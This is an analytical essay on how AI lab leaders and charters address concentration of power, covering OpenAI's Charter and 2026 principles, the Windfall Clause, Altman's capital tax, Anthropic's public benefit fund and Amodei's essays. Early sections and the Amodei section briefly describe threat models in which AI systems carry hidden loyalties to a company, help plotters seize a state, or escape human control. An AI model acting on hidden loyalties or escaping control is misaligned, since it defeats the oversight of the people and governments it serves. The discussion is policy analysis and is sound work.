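# What AI lab leaders and charters have said about avoiding undue concentration of power

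## Two ways power can concentrate, and what OpenAI has pledged

Since 2018, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised that the technology will not give a few people too much power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made this promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has repeated it many times. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has written long essays on related dangers. Other proposals would share the profits of AI or give outsiders a say in choosing a company's board. All of these are meant to prevent what is usually called "concentration of power," but power can concentrate in two different ways, and a promise that prevents one may not prevent the other.

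*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one route, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state by illegitimate means. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that do their work remove that check. A head of government might, for instance, replace army units with military robots that obey only him, and then ignore an election result. The plotters need not hold office. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about company leaders who build hidden loyalties into systems that the state later buys, or who keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

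Power can also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served ordinary people tolerably well partly because they needed those people. Besides the visible control people have through voting and consumer choice, they have less visible influence because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, firms and states lose much of their reason to keep people content, even if nobody planned it. The closest existing case is the rentier state, a country that lives off oil or similar revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Suppose a handful of AI firms came to earn much of what workers earn today, and a government drew most of its revenue from taxing those firms. Elections would continue, but a minister weighing a firm's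 request against the voters' would know that the firms funded most of the budget.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole might lose power to AI systems that no human really directs. A narrower version of this concern, gradual economic concentration, matters more for judging company promises. It is the lawful build-up of wealth and bargaining power in a few firms or people until others lose their political influence. This is a forecast, and it depends on a decline in labor's share of GDP that had not yet appeared in the US, where the paper's own figures put that share near 60 percent for over a century. The use of wealth to influence policy is more familiar, and Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which did this for decades while also swaying public attitudes.

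The slow route can lead into the fast one. A firm that runs a country's military logistics, its data centers and much of its civil service's software has the access that someone plotting a coup would need, and a state that relies on that firm will find it hard to inspect its systems or switch to another supplier. Kulveit and colleagues also expect states to automate their police and armies to gain efficiency and keep up with rivals, which removes the people who might have refused an order. But people can also lose their influence permanently without anyone seizing power, and monitoring designed to detect coups would miss that loss.

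### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits," OpenAI commits to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's good and to avoiding "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power."

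The pledge binds only OpenAI, and it covers what OpenAI enables. The company would plainly break it by knowingly supplying a model to help a general plan a takeover. The grammar leaves it somewhat unclear whether the second half of the pledge stands alone or only limits how OpenAI may use the influence mentioned in the first half. The broader reading, which covers today's products, seems better because the wording is "AI or AGI."

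OpenAI's pledge depends mostly on the word "unduly," which the Charter does not define. Any successful company gains some power, and so does any ministry that buys good software, so the word has to separate acceptable concentration from unacceptable concentration. OpenAI gives no market share or level of profit at which concentration becomes undue. It also doesn't specify whom the power would be over, which could include rival firms, voters and foreign countries. The Charter names nobody to decide what counts as undue, so OpenAI is left to judge its own conduct.

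On a generous reading, the clause covers both routes, since a slow build-up of wealth also concentrates power and could well be undue. But the clause refers to "uses," and the slow route may not involve any wrongful use. A customer who pays OpenAI to draft a contract or fix some code does nothing wrong. Power shifts only through the sum of such payments, and it shifts toward OpenAI itself. An employee could check every use against the Charter, approve them all, and still end up with the result the company promised to avoid. With a coup, the employee would at least know what to look for, though the Charter contains no procedure for looking in either case.

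OpenAI could write a sharper promise when it chose to. Elsewhere in the Charter it worries that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." One can quarrel over who would estimate those odds, and OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Still, there is an event and a consequence, and the clause on power has neither. (The pledge also has an awkward side. Carried out, it would fold two leading projects into one, which means less racing and fewer hands.)

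The Charter's remaining promise is that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), an AI Now Institute report on AI companies' corporate structures, opens with this line beside similar declarations from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A fiduciary is someone legally obliged to put another's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can ordinarily sue a trustee who breaches that duty, but humanity can't sue OpenAI, and the Charter gives nobody the right to sue on its behalf. Any enforcement must therefore come from elsewhere, chiefly from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors. OpenAI did anticipate competing interests. In the same paragraph of the Charter, it says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among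 employees and stakeholders.

### The principles of 2026

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on June 24, 2026. Two months earlier, on April 26, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles*. He described the danger more concretely than the Charter does, as "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people. He would rather see power decentralized among people. Under the first principle, democratization, he says OpenAI will resist AI's potential to consolidate power, give everyone access, and ensure that key decisions are made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone. Under the third, universal prosperity, he suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates.

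In one respect, this improves on the 2018 Charter, which discussed harmful uses. OpenAI's chief executive has now named companies, a group that includes OpenAI, as possible holders of too much power. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more political in tone and more focused on the present. In June, OpenAI (2026) added in its public policy agenda that the five principles also shape how it engages in public policy, so its lobbying can at least be judged against them.

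However, "resist," like "unduly," has no defined trigger. Altman does not explain what OpenAI would do if it were among the small handful, as it arguably already is. He also does not say which decisions democratic bodies should make, or promise to obey them. He leaves the new economic models to governments, though elsewhere he has proposed a tax on capital, which is much more specific. Income alone would not restore influence, either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens come to live on payments that a state funds from AI, the state gains leverage over them, so redistribution moves the problem from the economy into politics.

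Altman's principles omit the pledge to stop competing. The nearest thing to it is his expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before it proceeds, but this doesn't oblige OpenAI to stand aside for a rival. He gives no reason for the omission, although under his fifth principle, adaptability, he promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change."

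A likely reason is that Altman has come to see a single leading project as the greater danger. In February 2026, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*, he called it "disastrously bad" to concentrate all AI power in one company or country, even in the name of safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power." A promise to stop competing fits poorly with that view, so leaving it out may be consistent, at least on the question of power. But it was the only promise in the Charter that a specified condition would trigger, and because OpenAI kept the Charter online, an outsider could not tell whether the promise still held.

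### Does wide access spread power?

The 2026 principles rest on an argument that OpenAI has made for years. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed decentralized power among the benefits of democratized access. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman presented individual empowerment as the alternative to authoritarian governments that use AI for mass surveillance. He also conceded that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up" and might require early intervention, which comes close to describing the slow route. Futurism's *A Warning?* highlighted that line.

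Altman put the case most vividly in an April 2026 blog post, written after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* quotes the central passage, in which Altman compares the conflicts within the AI industry to a "ring of power," after the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts those who want to rule with it. He wrote that once people have seen AGI, they can't stop trying to control it. The only solution he could come up with was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring." The two ways he saw to do this were empowering individuals and keeping the democratic system in control. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes another line from the post: "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies."

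Wide access to AI can help guard against a coup, because plotters have less of an advantage if opponents, journalists and the army's own auditors have equally strong systems. This holds only while the models a company sells are roughly as capable as the ones it uses internally. Wide access also gives more people the means to do harm.

It is much weaker against gradual economic concentration, because customers do not control the service they use. A subscriber can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI sets the price and the rules, chooses what to release and can withdraw it. Altman wants to allow users as much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can, but he can imagine periods when the company would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience." A company that can make that trade for everyone else already holds a good deal of power. OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman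 voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) points out, though in 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Because a company that sells access earns more as access widens, economic power could concentrate among the sellers even if everyone on Earth had an excellent AI assistant.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly answered this objection on June 8, 2026. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) rejects a future in which a few institutions hold "most of the capability and most of the upside." Because "upside" includes money, this is the plainest statement against the slow route that OpenAI's leaders have signed. They want to give every person a "personal AGI," and they say affordability, open ecosystems and public oversight also matter. They also favor an international organization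 that could help slow frontier development when needed.

Altman and Pachocki's model is electricity, which changed life in rural American towns as it spread. The comparison is a good one, perhaps better than they intended, because the public also gained some control over the suppliers. Much of rural America got its power through cooperatives that the customers owned and the federal government financed, while state commissions regulated what private utilities could charge. Altman and Pachocki offer no comparable limit on OpenAI's share of the capability or the upside. ThePrint reported that the plan appeared as the company was filing to sell stock to the public, and new shareholders will want OpenAI's share to grow.

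OpenAI's best reply combines several of these statements. It is that customers don't have to accept whatever one supplier decides, because they can switch to rival companies or open-weight models, and that elected governments have authority over all the suppliers. Under the alternative, a few careful guardians would hold the technology back for everyone's safety, which is itself the concentration that people fear. In an August interview that SiliconANGLE reported, Altman said that some people are so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety."

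This is persuasive on prices and terms of service, since a firm with close rivals can't dictate much. It is less persuasive on politics, where firms that compete hard for customers can share an interest in light regulation. Platformer lists OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards that the governor vetoed, its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and its support for an Illinois bill that would shield it from some liability. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) All of this is lawful, and some of it may be sensible, but the slow route depends on this step from money to policy. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thinks the incentives of a few organizations are moving the industry toward concentration without anyone planning it. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system,"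 though he grants that many lab leaders are thoughtful people.

Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, has written the fullest account of the slow route to come out of the company, though he was writing for himself. His team studies how free societies can adapt to advanced AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) calls concentration of power the most serious category of risk in the long run. He argues that states may soon draw their revenue from data centers and their force from machines, and that people can then be losing power even while they continue to vote. He wants a balance in which no actor "or small set of actors" can dominate the rest, which rules out control of the economy by an oligopoly as well as by one company. This test is stricter than competition, because three AI firms could compete fiercely and still dominate everyone else together. Ball also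 opposes the most radical decentralization possible, since a world where any malicious person can easily harm thousands is badly balanced too. He shares James Madison's doubt about whether "parchment barriers" can hold back power, and admits that his team has more questions than answers about how to build anything stronger.

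## Plans to share the profits of AI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter didn't specify how much concentration of power would be undue, but *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at the University of Oxford, gave a threshold for profits. It proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach roughly 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company would have to earn about $1.2 trillion in a year, before tax, to reach that threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned a comparable share.

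### A promise made before the money exists

Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would bind the company afterward. The idea depends on timing. A company that has no idea whether it will ever earn a windfall gives up little by promising to share one, while a company that can see the money coming has every reason to refuse. The authors put rough numbers on this. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, which would oblige it to give away about $488 billion every year from then on. After discounting for the long wait and the long odds, they value that promise at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still cheap for a company with a real chance at trillions.)

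The company would sign with a "distributor," the body that receives the money and spends it for the public. As a party to the contract, the distributor could sue a company that failed to pay, which nobody can do under OpenAI's Charter. Small payments would start well before the windfall, partly because a company that had paid for years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant the promise seriously.

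O'Keefe and colleagues think self-interest could lead companies to sign. A good reputation helps with customers and, more to the point, with hiring: one study they cite found that firms known for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor name. The clause would also work as political insurance. While the US was developing the atomic bomb, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, made so much from uranium that its profits became a political liability, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare. (The governor turned it down, because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.)

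O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people who expect to benefit if a signatory succeeds might pressure governments to leave it alone, and they list this among the reasons for a company to sign. Rich companies acquire political protection in much the same way. The clause could therefore add to a firm's political power while spreading some of its money, which would be a drawback for everyone else.

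US company law could be an obstacle, because directors must act in the company's interest, and promising to give away a tenth of its profits seems contrary to that. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, allows charitable gifts, but its courts expect them to be reasonable. As a guide, judges look to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, which would be excessive pay for running a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but such a large gain was unlikely when he received them.

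The legal argument seems sound, if untested, and it has become easier to make now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. But the argument weakens as a windfall starts to look likely, because the expected cost of the promise rises. Directors then find the promise harder to justify and are less willing to make it. "The Windfall Clause" anticipates this and calls the project time-sensitive.

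### What a company would owe

The payments work like income tax brackets. In the paper's illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company with profits of 2% of GWP pays nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of the remaining 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits.

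The table below applies O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets to a few market structures. Only the first row is their example, and they do not compare market structures themselves.

| Who earns the profits | Total profits (% of GWP) | Total owed (% of GWP) | Share of profits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2 | 0.209 | about 10% |
| One firm | 1.5 | 0.109 | about 7% |
| Three firms with 0.5 each | 1.5 | 0.012 | under 1% |
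| One firm | 10 | 1.809 | about 18% |

Three rivals that together earn as much as a single giant would owe about a ninth of what the giant owes, because none of them reaches the 20% bracket. The clause would collect almost nothing from a market with several strong AI firms, which is a serious gap because such a market looks more likely than one with a single winner and, in Ball's view, can be just as dangerous. Raising the rate in the second bracket would help. So would adding the signatories' profits together before applying the brackets, though each company would then pay more whenever its rivals did well.

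Profit is also an awkward trigger because a company that spends everything it earns on computing power may report little profit even as its customers become unable to do without it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in long-term contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, when it went public in November 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using market value as the trigger instead, since managers can't easily push it down without upsetting shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

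### Objections, and a lack of signatures

With trillions of dollars at stake, companies would look for ways out of a pledge to share profits. They could book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting all its subsidiaries' profits. Companies could try to pay shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only out of what remains after a company's debts, and a binding pledge would count as a debt. They could also sell the AI to a company outside the agreement, but the sale price would itself count as profit, leaving shareholders worse off unless the buyer overpaid. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have found every loophole.

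They also ask how the clause can do the public so much good if it costs firms so little. Part of their answer is that some benefits come before any payment, because people worry less about losing their jobs to AI if they know they will get a share of the gains. This is less convincing than their replies on evasion, since the reassurance is only worth having if the eventual payments would be large enough. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that they are "not very confident" companies should adopt the clause, and they hoped mainly to start a discussion.

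No AI company, including OpenAI, is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. OpenAI helped fund the research behind it, and the lead author, O'Keefe, listed an OpenAI email address as his contact. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, models the decision to sign, treating AI development as a race in which firms are tempted to skimp on safety. In the model, firms benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. The lack of known signatories since then does not fit the model well, although O'Keefe and colleagues had only sketched the clause, and companies would have needed a finished contract.

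Even if AI companies signed the clause, it would redistribute some of their profits without changing who controls the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that immense wealth could concentrate cultural and political power in the hands of AI companies' shareholders, possibly for a long time. Yet in their own example, the company keeps nine-tenths of its profits, and its shareholders keep all of their votes. Even a company earning a tenth of everything the world produces would keep more than four-fifths of its profits. Companies might also keep some control over the money they give away, since O'Keefe and colleagues suggest winning them over by giving them some say in how the distributor spends it. They also suggest letting the public elect some of the people in charge of the spending, which would shift control away from the companies.

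### Altman's tax on capital

Altman has proposed taxes, which would not depend on companies volunteering. In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything," he predicted that AI would shift even more power from labor to capital and concluded that the US should tax capital directly. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a new American Equity Fund. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value, excluding buildings, in cash. The fund would then distribute dollars and shares to every citizen over 18.

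He estimated that within a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. He started with US companies worth about $50 trillion and private land worth about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which is close to his estimate. Much of this depends on the assumed growth, since the same tax on 2021 values would have paid each adult $8,000. The estimate is also somewhat high because he counted all companies, although smaller ones would be exempt.

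Altman's proposed tax on company value is a better remedy for gradual economic concentration than the Windfall Clause. He chose to tax value because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. Payments would begin at once, without waiting for a windfall, and three companies worth $1 trillion each would together owe as much as one worth $3 trillion.

It might also move some control, because shares normally come with votes. If the fund kept the shares it received, it would own about 22% of every large American company after ten years. Altman left open who would vote them. If the government did, it would become a dominant shareholder across the economy, which would be very useful to a president with authoritarian ambitions. If citizens got the shares and sold them, the votes would gradually return to people with the money to buy the shares. It would probably be safest for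 citizens to keep the shares and vote them individually, though most small shareholders don't vote.

The plan's larger weakness is that it binds nobody until Congress passes it, and Altman did not commit OpenAI to paying anything in the meantime. He has also moved on to other versions. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether people might one day receive "universal basic compute," a share of an AI model's computing capacity that they could use, sell or give away. That would give people something closer to the technology itself, although a company would still run the machines.

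In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund. Fortune (2026) described it as a nationally managed fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. OpenAI left the financing to be worked out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That makes OpenAI's proposal vaguer than the one in its chief executive's 2021 essay, which gave a tax rate, a detail that companies and legislators would fight over. Readers could use that rate to estimate roughly what a company like OpenAI would owe each year.

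### What the companies have done themselves

Taxes, which Amodei also supports, need a legislature, but companies can give up profits on their own. OpenAI once capped what investors could earn from the for-profit arm it created in 2019. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues treated the cap as a variant of their windfall clause. It was the closest that any leading AI company has come to a working version of one.

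OpenAI has since removed the cap. In May 2025, Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October that gave investors ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the stock price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

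The Foundation may well be better off under this arrangement if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, since it shares in the gains from the beginning. But if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, the Foundation is worse off, because the old cap would have sent it nearly everything above the limit. That extreme case was the reason for having a cap. Altman's explanation also has the same problem as the brackets, because strong competitors make a single winner less likely but can still earn just as much together. OpenAI's arrangement goes further than the others on control, because the Foundation also appoints the company's directors.

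Anthropic announced its own plan on October 18, 2026, a month before its shares went on sale to the public. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. For comparison, Google promised its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits when it went public in 2004.

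The fund's potential size depends on what the 50% is measured against. If each step is a 50% rise over the previous one, a tenfold rise in Anthropic's value would include five full steps and bring the fund to 15% of the company. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same rise would include 18 steps and bring the fund to 41%. Both figures are upper limits because the board can decline to add anything. As of October 21, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline. EconoTimes reported that day that the company had also not named the fund's overseers or any recipients. Anthropic promised to publish more in the coming months.

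O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a similar plan, in which a company would issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a certain level. Anthropic changed that design by making the additions optional and putting the shares in a limited liability company that it owns outright, so the shares still belong to Anthropic until the fund gives them away. The company says this structure lets it give in different ways, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers displaced by AI. Limited liability companies also face fewer disclosure requirements than charitable foundations, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

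Stockholders had not yet approved the 5% when EconoTimes wrote about it, and in mid-November ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) still described it as a pledge. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares, including those it holds through a subsidiary, so the fund probably can't vote the shares it holds. Anthropic keeps control over the spending unless it sets up an independent body to take over.

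Anthropic did prohibit using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. This restriction is useful, but it doesn't limit what Anthropic spends on lobbying from its other money. Direct payments could also give a company the same leverage over recipients that Kulveit and colleagues feared a state would gain. For example, a town of former office workers who receive monthly checks from Anthropic would have a reason to oppose any law that threatened the company's profits.

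Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Employees can pledge shares too, which Anthropic matches, and about half of them take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, including the new fund's 5%. If everyone follows through, this would be one of the largest transfers of private wealth ever made.

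But donating wealth does not necessarily reduce a founder's control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock sale, explains that a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, although a separate trust chooses most of the board. The special share has no claim on profits, so the founders could donate 80% of their wealth, or all of it, without losing that majority as a result.

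## What Dario Amodei has said about autocracy, AI companies and wealth

Altman's statements on power are rarely longer than a few paragraphs, but Dario Amodei has discussed the subject in two long essays. In the first, from October 2024, he wrote mainly about autocratic governments. In the second, from January 2026, he also raised concerns about AI companies and very large private fortunes.

### A lead for the democracies

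Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly hopeful about what "powerful AI" could do for health and poverty. He uses the term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. He is much less hopeful about politics. Almost everyone wants a malaria vaccine to work, but "human conflict is adversarial," and AI can help either side. Amodei therefore sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favor democracy. If anything, he thinks it may favor autocracy, because it improves propaganda and surveillance. He also recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalize China.

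Amodei proposes an "entente," a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI and stay there, at least for a while. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its rivals would be isolated and would do better to accept the same offer than to compete. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US program that shared civilian nuclear technology.

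The comparison with Atoms for Peace understates how much power the coalition would have. Countries kept the reactors they received under that program, but a country that joined the coalition might receive AI as a service from data centers abroad, which the coalition could switch off during a trade dispute. Amodei's plan guards against a takeover by autocrats by concentrating power in the coalition and the few companies that supply it. He admits that it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to reward and when to threaten, but he does not say who would make them. In his defense, democratic governments answer to voters, and he also wants to give dissidents everywhere uncensored AI.

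In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacks the strategy on different grounds. He mentions concentration of power only briefly, noting that some supporters privately call the plan "hegemony." He mainly argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race," in which both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and he expects China to respond to a Western sprint with its own, so that both cut corners on safety.

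Tegmark would have each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that people can control, but they could not deploy AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe. The US and China would then press everyone else to adopt similar rules. (He writes of "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world," which is not an obvious cure for hegemony.)

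In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that stopping the development of powerful AI is "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is so simple that others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, autocracies would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. But if democracies deny autocracies chips, he writes, democracies gain a lead of a few years, which they can use to build AI more carefully. Laws that apply to every company could restrain the race within democracies.

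This is a strong argument against one side halting alone. It is weaker against Tegmark's proposal, which relies on each government's fear of losing control of its own AI and so requires less trust between governments. The disagreement is over how likely that loss of control is. A few extra years may not be enough if AGI will probably escape control, but if it probably won't, an autocracy with the best AI looks like the greater danger. Amodei's answer also requires the democracies to use their lead to work on safety, and he concedes that US policymakers have largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic asked for.

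The 2024 essay gives far less space to economic distribution. Amodei covers inequality within countries in one item of a list, and how people will earn a living in a few paragraphs near the end. He thinks people will keep working for a while at whatever AI does relatively badly. After that, he thinks society will need a new arrangement, perhaps a large universal basic income plus something "no one today has done a good job of envisioning." He says he kept this part short because of "a lack of clear answers."

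Amodei was fairly optimistic that people in rich countries would get access to new treatments, partly because their governments respond to citizens' demands. Fifteen months later, he worried that such governments might no longer need to do so.

### Four tools for seizing power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses the seizure of power separately from the concentration of wealth, with different dangers and defenses for each. He starts with four tools for seizing power. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies or follow every citizen around at home. AI surveillance could read a whole country's communications and list the people who disagree with the government. AI companions that had known their users for years could talk many of them into almost any belief. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck," could plan how to use the other three. Drones and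 strategic advice also have legitimate uses in defending democracies, so he does not want to ban either outright.

Amodei then ranks the actors who might misuse these tools. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with autocracy and a working surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second, because their safeguards depend on repression requiring many willing people, and with AI it requires very few. Autocracies that only host large data centers come third, since they could seize the machines but could not build better models.

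Amodei lists AI companies last, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. They have the data centers, the models, the expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Propaganda would be the easiest tool for them to use, because a company could shift its users' opinions through its own chatbot.

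The ranking makes sense for actors working alone. It is less useful for the case that worries Davidson and his co-authors, in which a company builds a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then buys. The company would gain the use of both the state's legitimacy and its drones. Amodei says that links between AI companies and governments need limits, but he doesn't propose any specific ones.

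He also considers whether rival powers with equally good AI would keep one another in check. He says they might prevent a single country from conquering the world, but each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. He adds that whoever leads may be able to pull further ahead, because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei says democracies should guard against seizures of power by refusing to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centers. He also says they should arm themselves with AI but treat domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely off limits. Existing law may not be enough to prevent these abuses. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could now use those recordings to map people's loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws,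 perhaps even a constitutional amendment. He fears that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button" and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. He would like the world to treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let any one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or manipulate the public through their products. These promises are much clearer than OpenAI's promise not to "unduly concentrate power," since an auditor could look for stockpiled drones or unexplained use of computing power. But Amodei says only that such promises may have value, and he does not make them on Anthropic's behalf in the essay.

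### Wealth that needs no force

Like Kulveit and colleagues a year earlier, Amodei starts his economic argument from the premise that democracy rests on the leverage people have because the economy needs them, and that AI may remove that leverage. His own concern is that the owners of AI and related businesses could become so rich that they effectively control government policy, through influence rather than force.

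The LessWrong essay *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* adds that workers' leverage is historically unusual. It arose because industrialization brought many workers together in cities, where they could organize and strike, and states came to rely on their participation. If so, the last two centuries are a poor guide to what happens once employers stop needing workers. Amodei thinks this change may already have begun. He has also said that power in AI has concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident," which fits the slow route, where there may be no plot to detect.

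Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when the essay came out. As Amodei notes, this measures accumulated wealth against a single year's output, but it works well enough as a rough comparison. He then imagines a future in which AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on them take in about $3 trillion a year and are worth about $30 trillion. Anyone who owned a tenth of that value would have five times Rockefeller's share, measured against today's GDP.

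Amodei gets his $3 trillion by valuing all human labor at $60 trillion a year and supposing that one company does a quarter of that work for a fifth of the price. That company would earn 5% of the total. He doesn't mention that other businesses and their customers would save $12 trillion, four times what the AI company earned, because the same work used to cost $15 trillion. The AI company's revenue would therefore greatly understate how much leverage workers lost, and a tax on AI companies alone would not reach most of that money.

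The Windfall Clause would also miss much of it. A company with $3 trillion in revenue would enter the clause's 20% bracket only if its profit margin reached 40%.

His remedies for the two dangers differ in who has to act and who could make them act:

| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Who must act | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Seizure by an autocracy | Sellers of chips and chipmaking tools | The US and allied governments |
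| Legal limits on surveillance and propaganda | Seizure by a democracy's own government | Governments | Courts |
| Public commitments | Seizure by an AI company | Companies that choose to make them | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Progressive or AI-specific taxes | Concentrated wealth | Companies or rich individuals | Tax authorities, after a law passes |
| Philanthropy | Concentrated wealth | Willing donors | Usually nobody |
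| Distance from political alliances | Wealth steering policy | Each AI company | Nobody |

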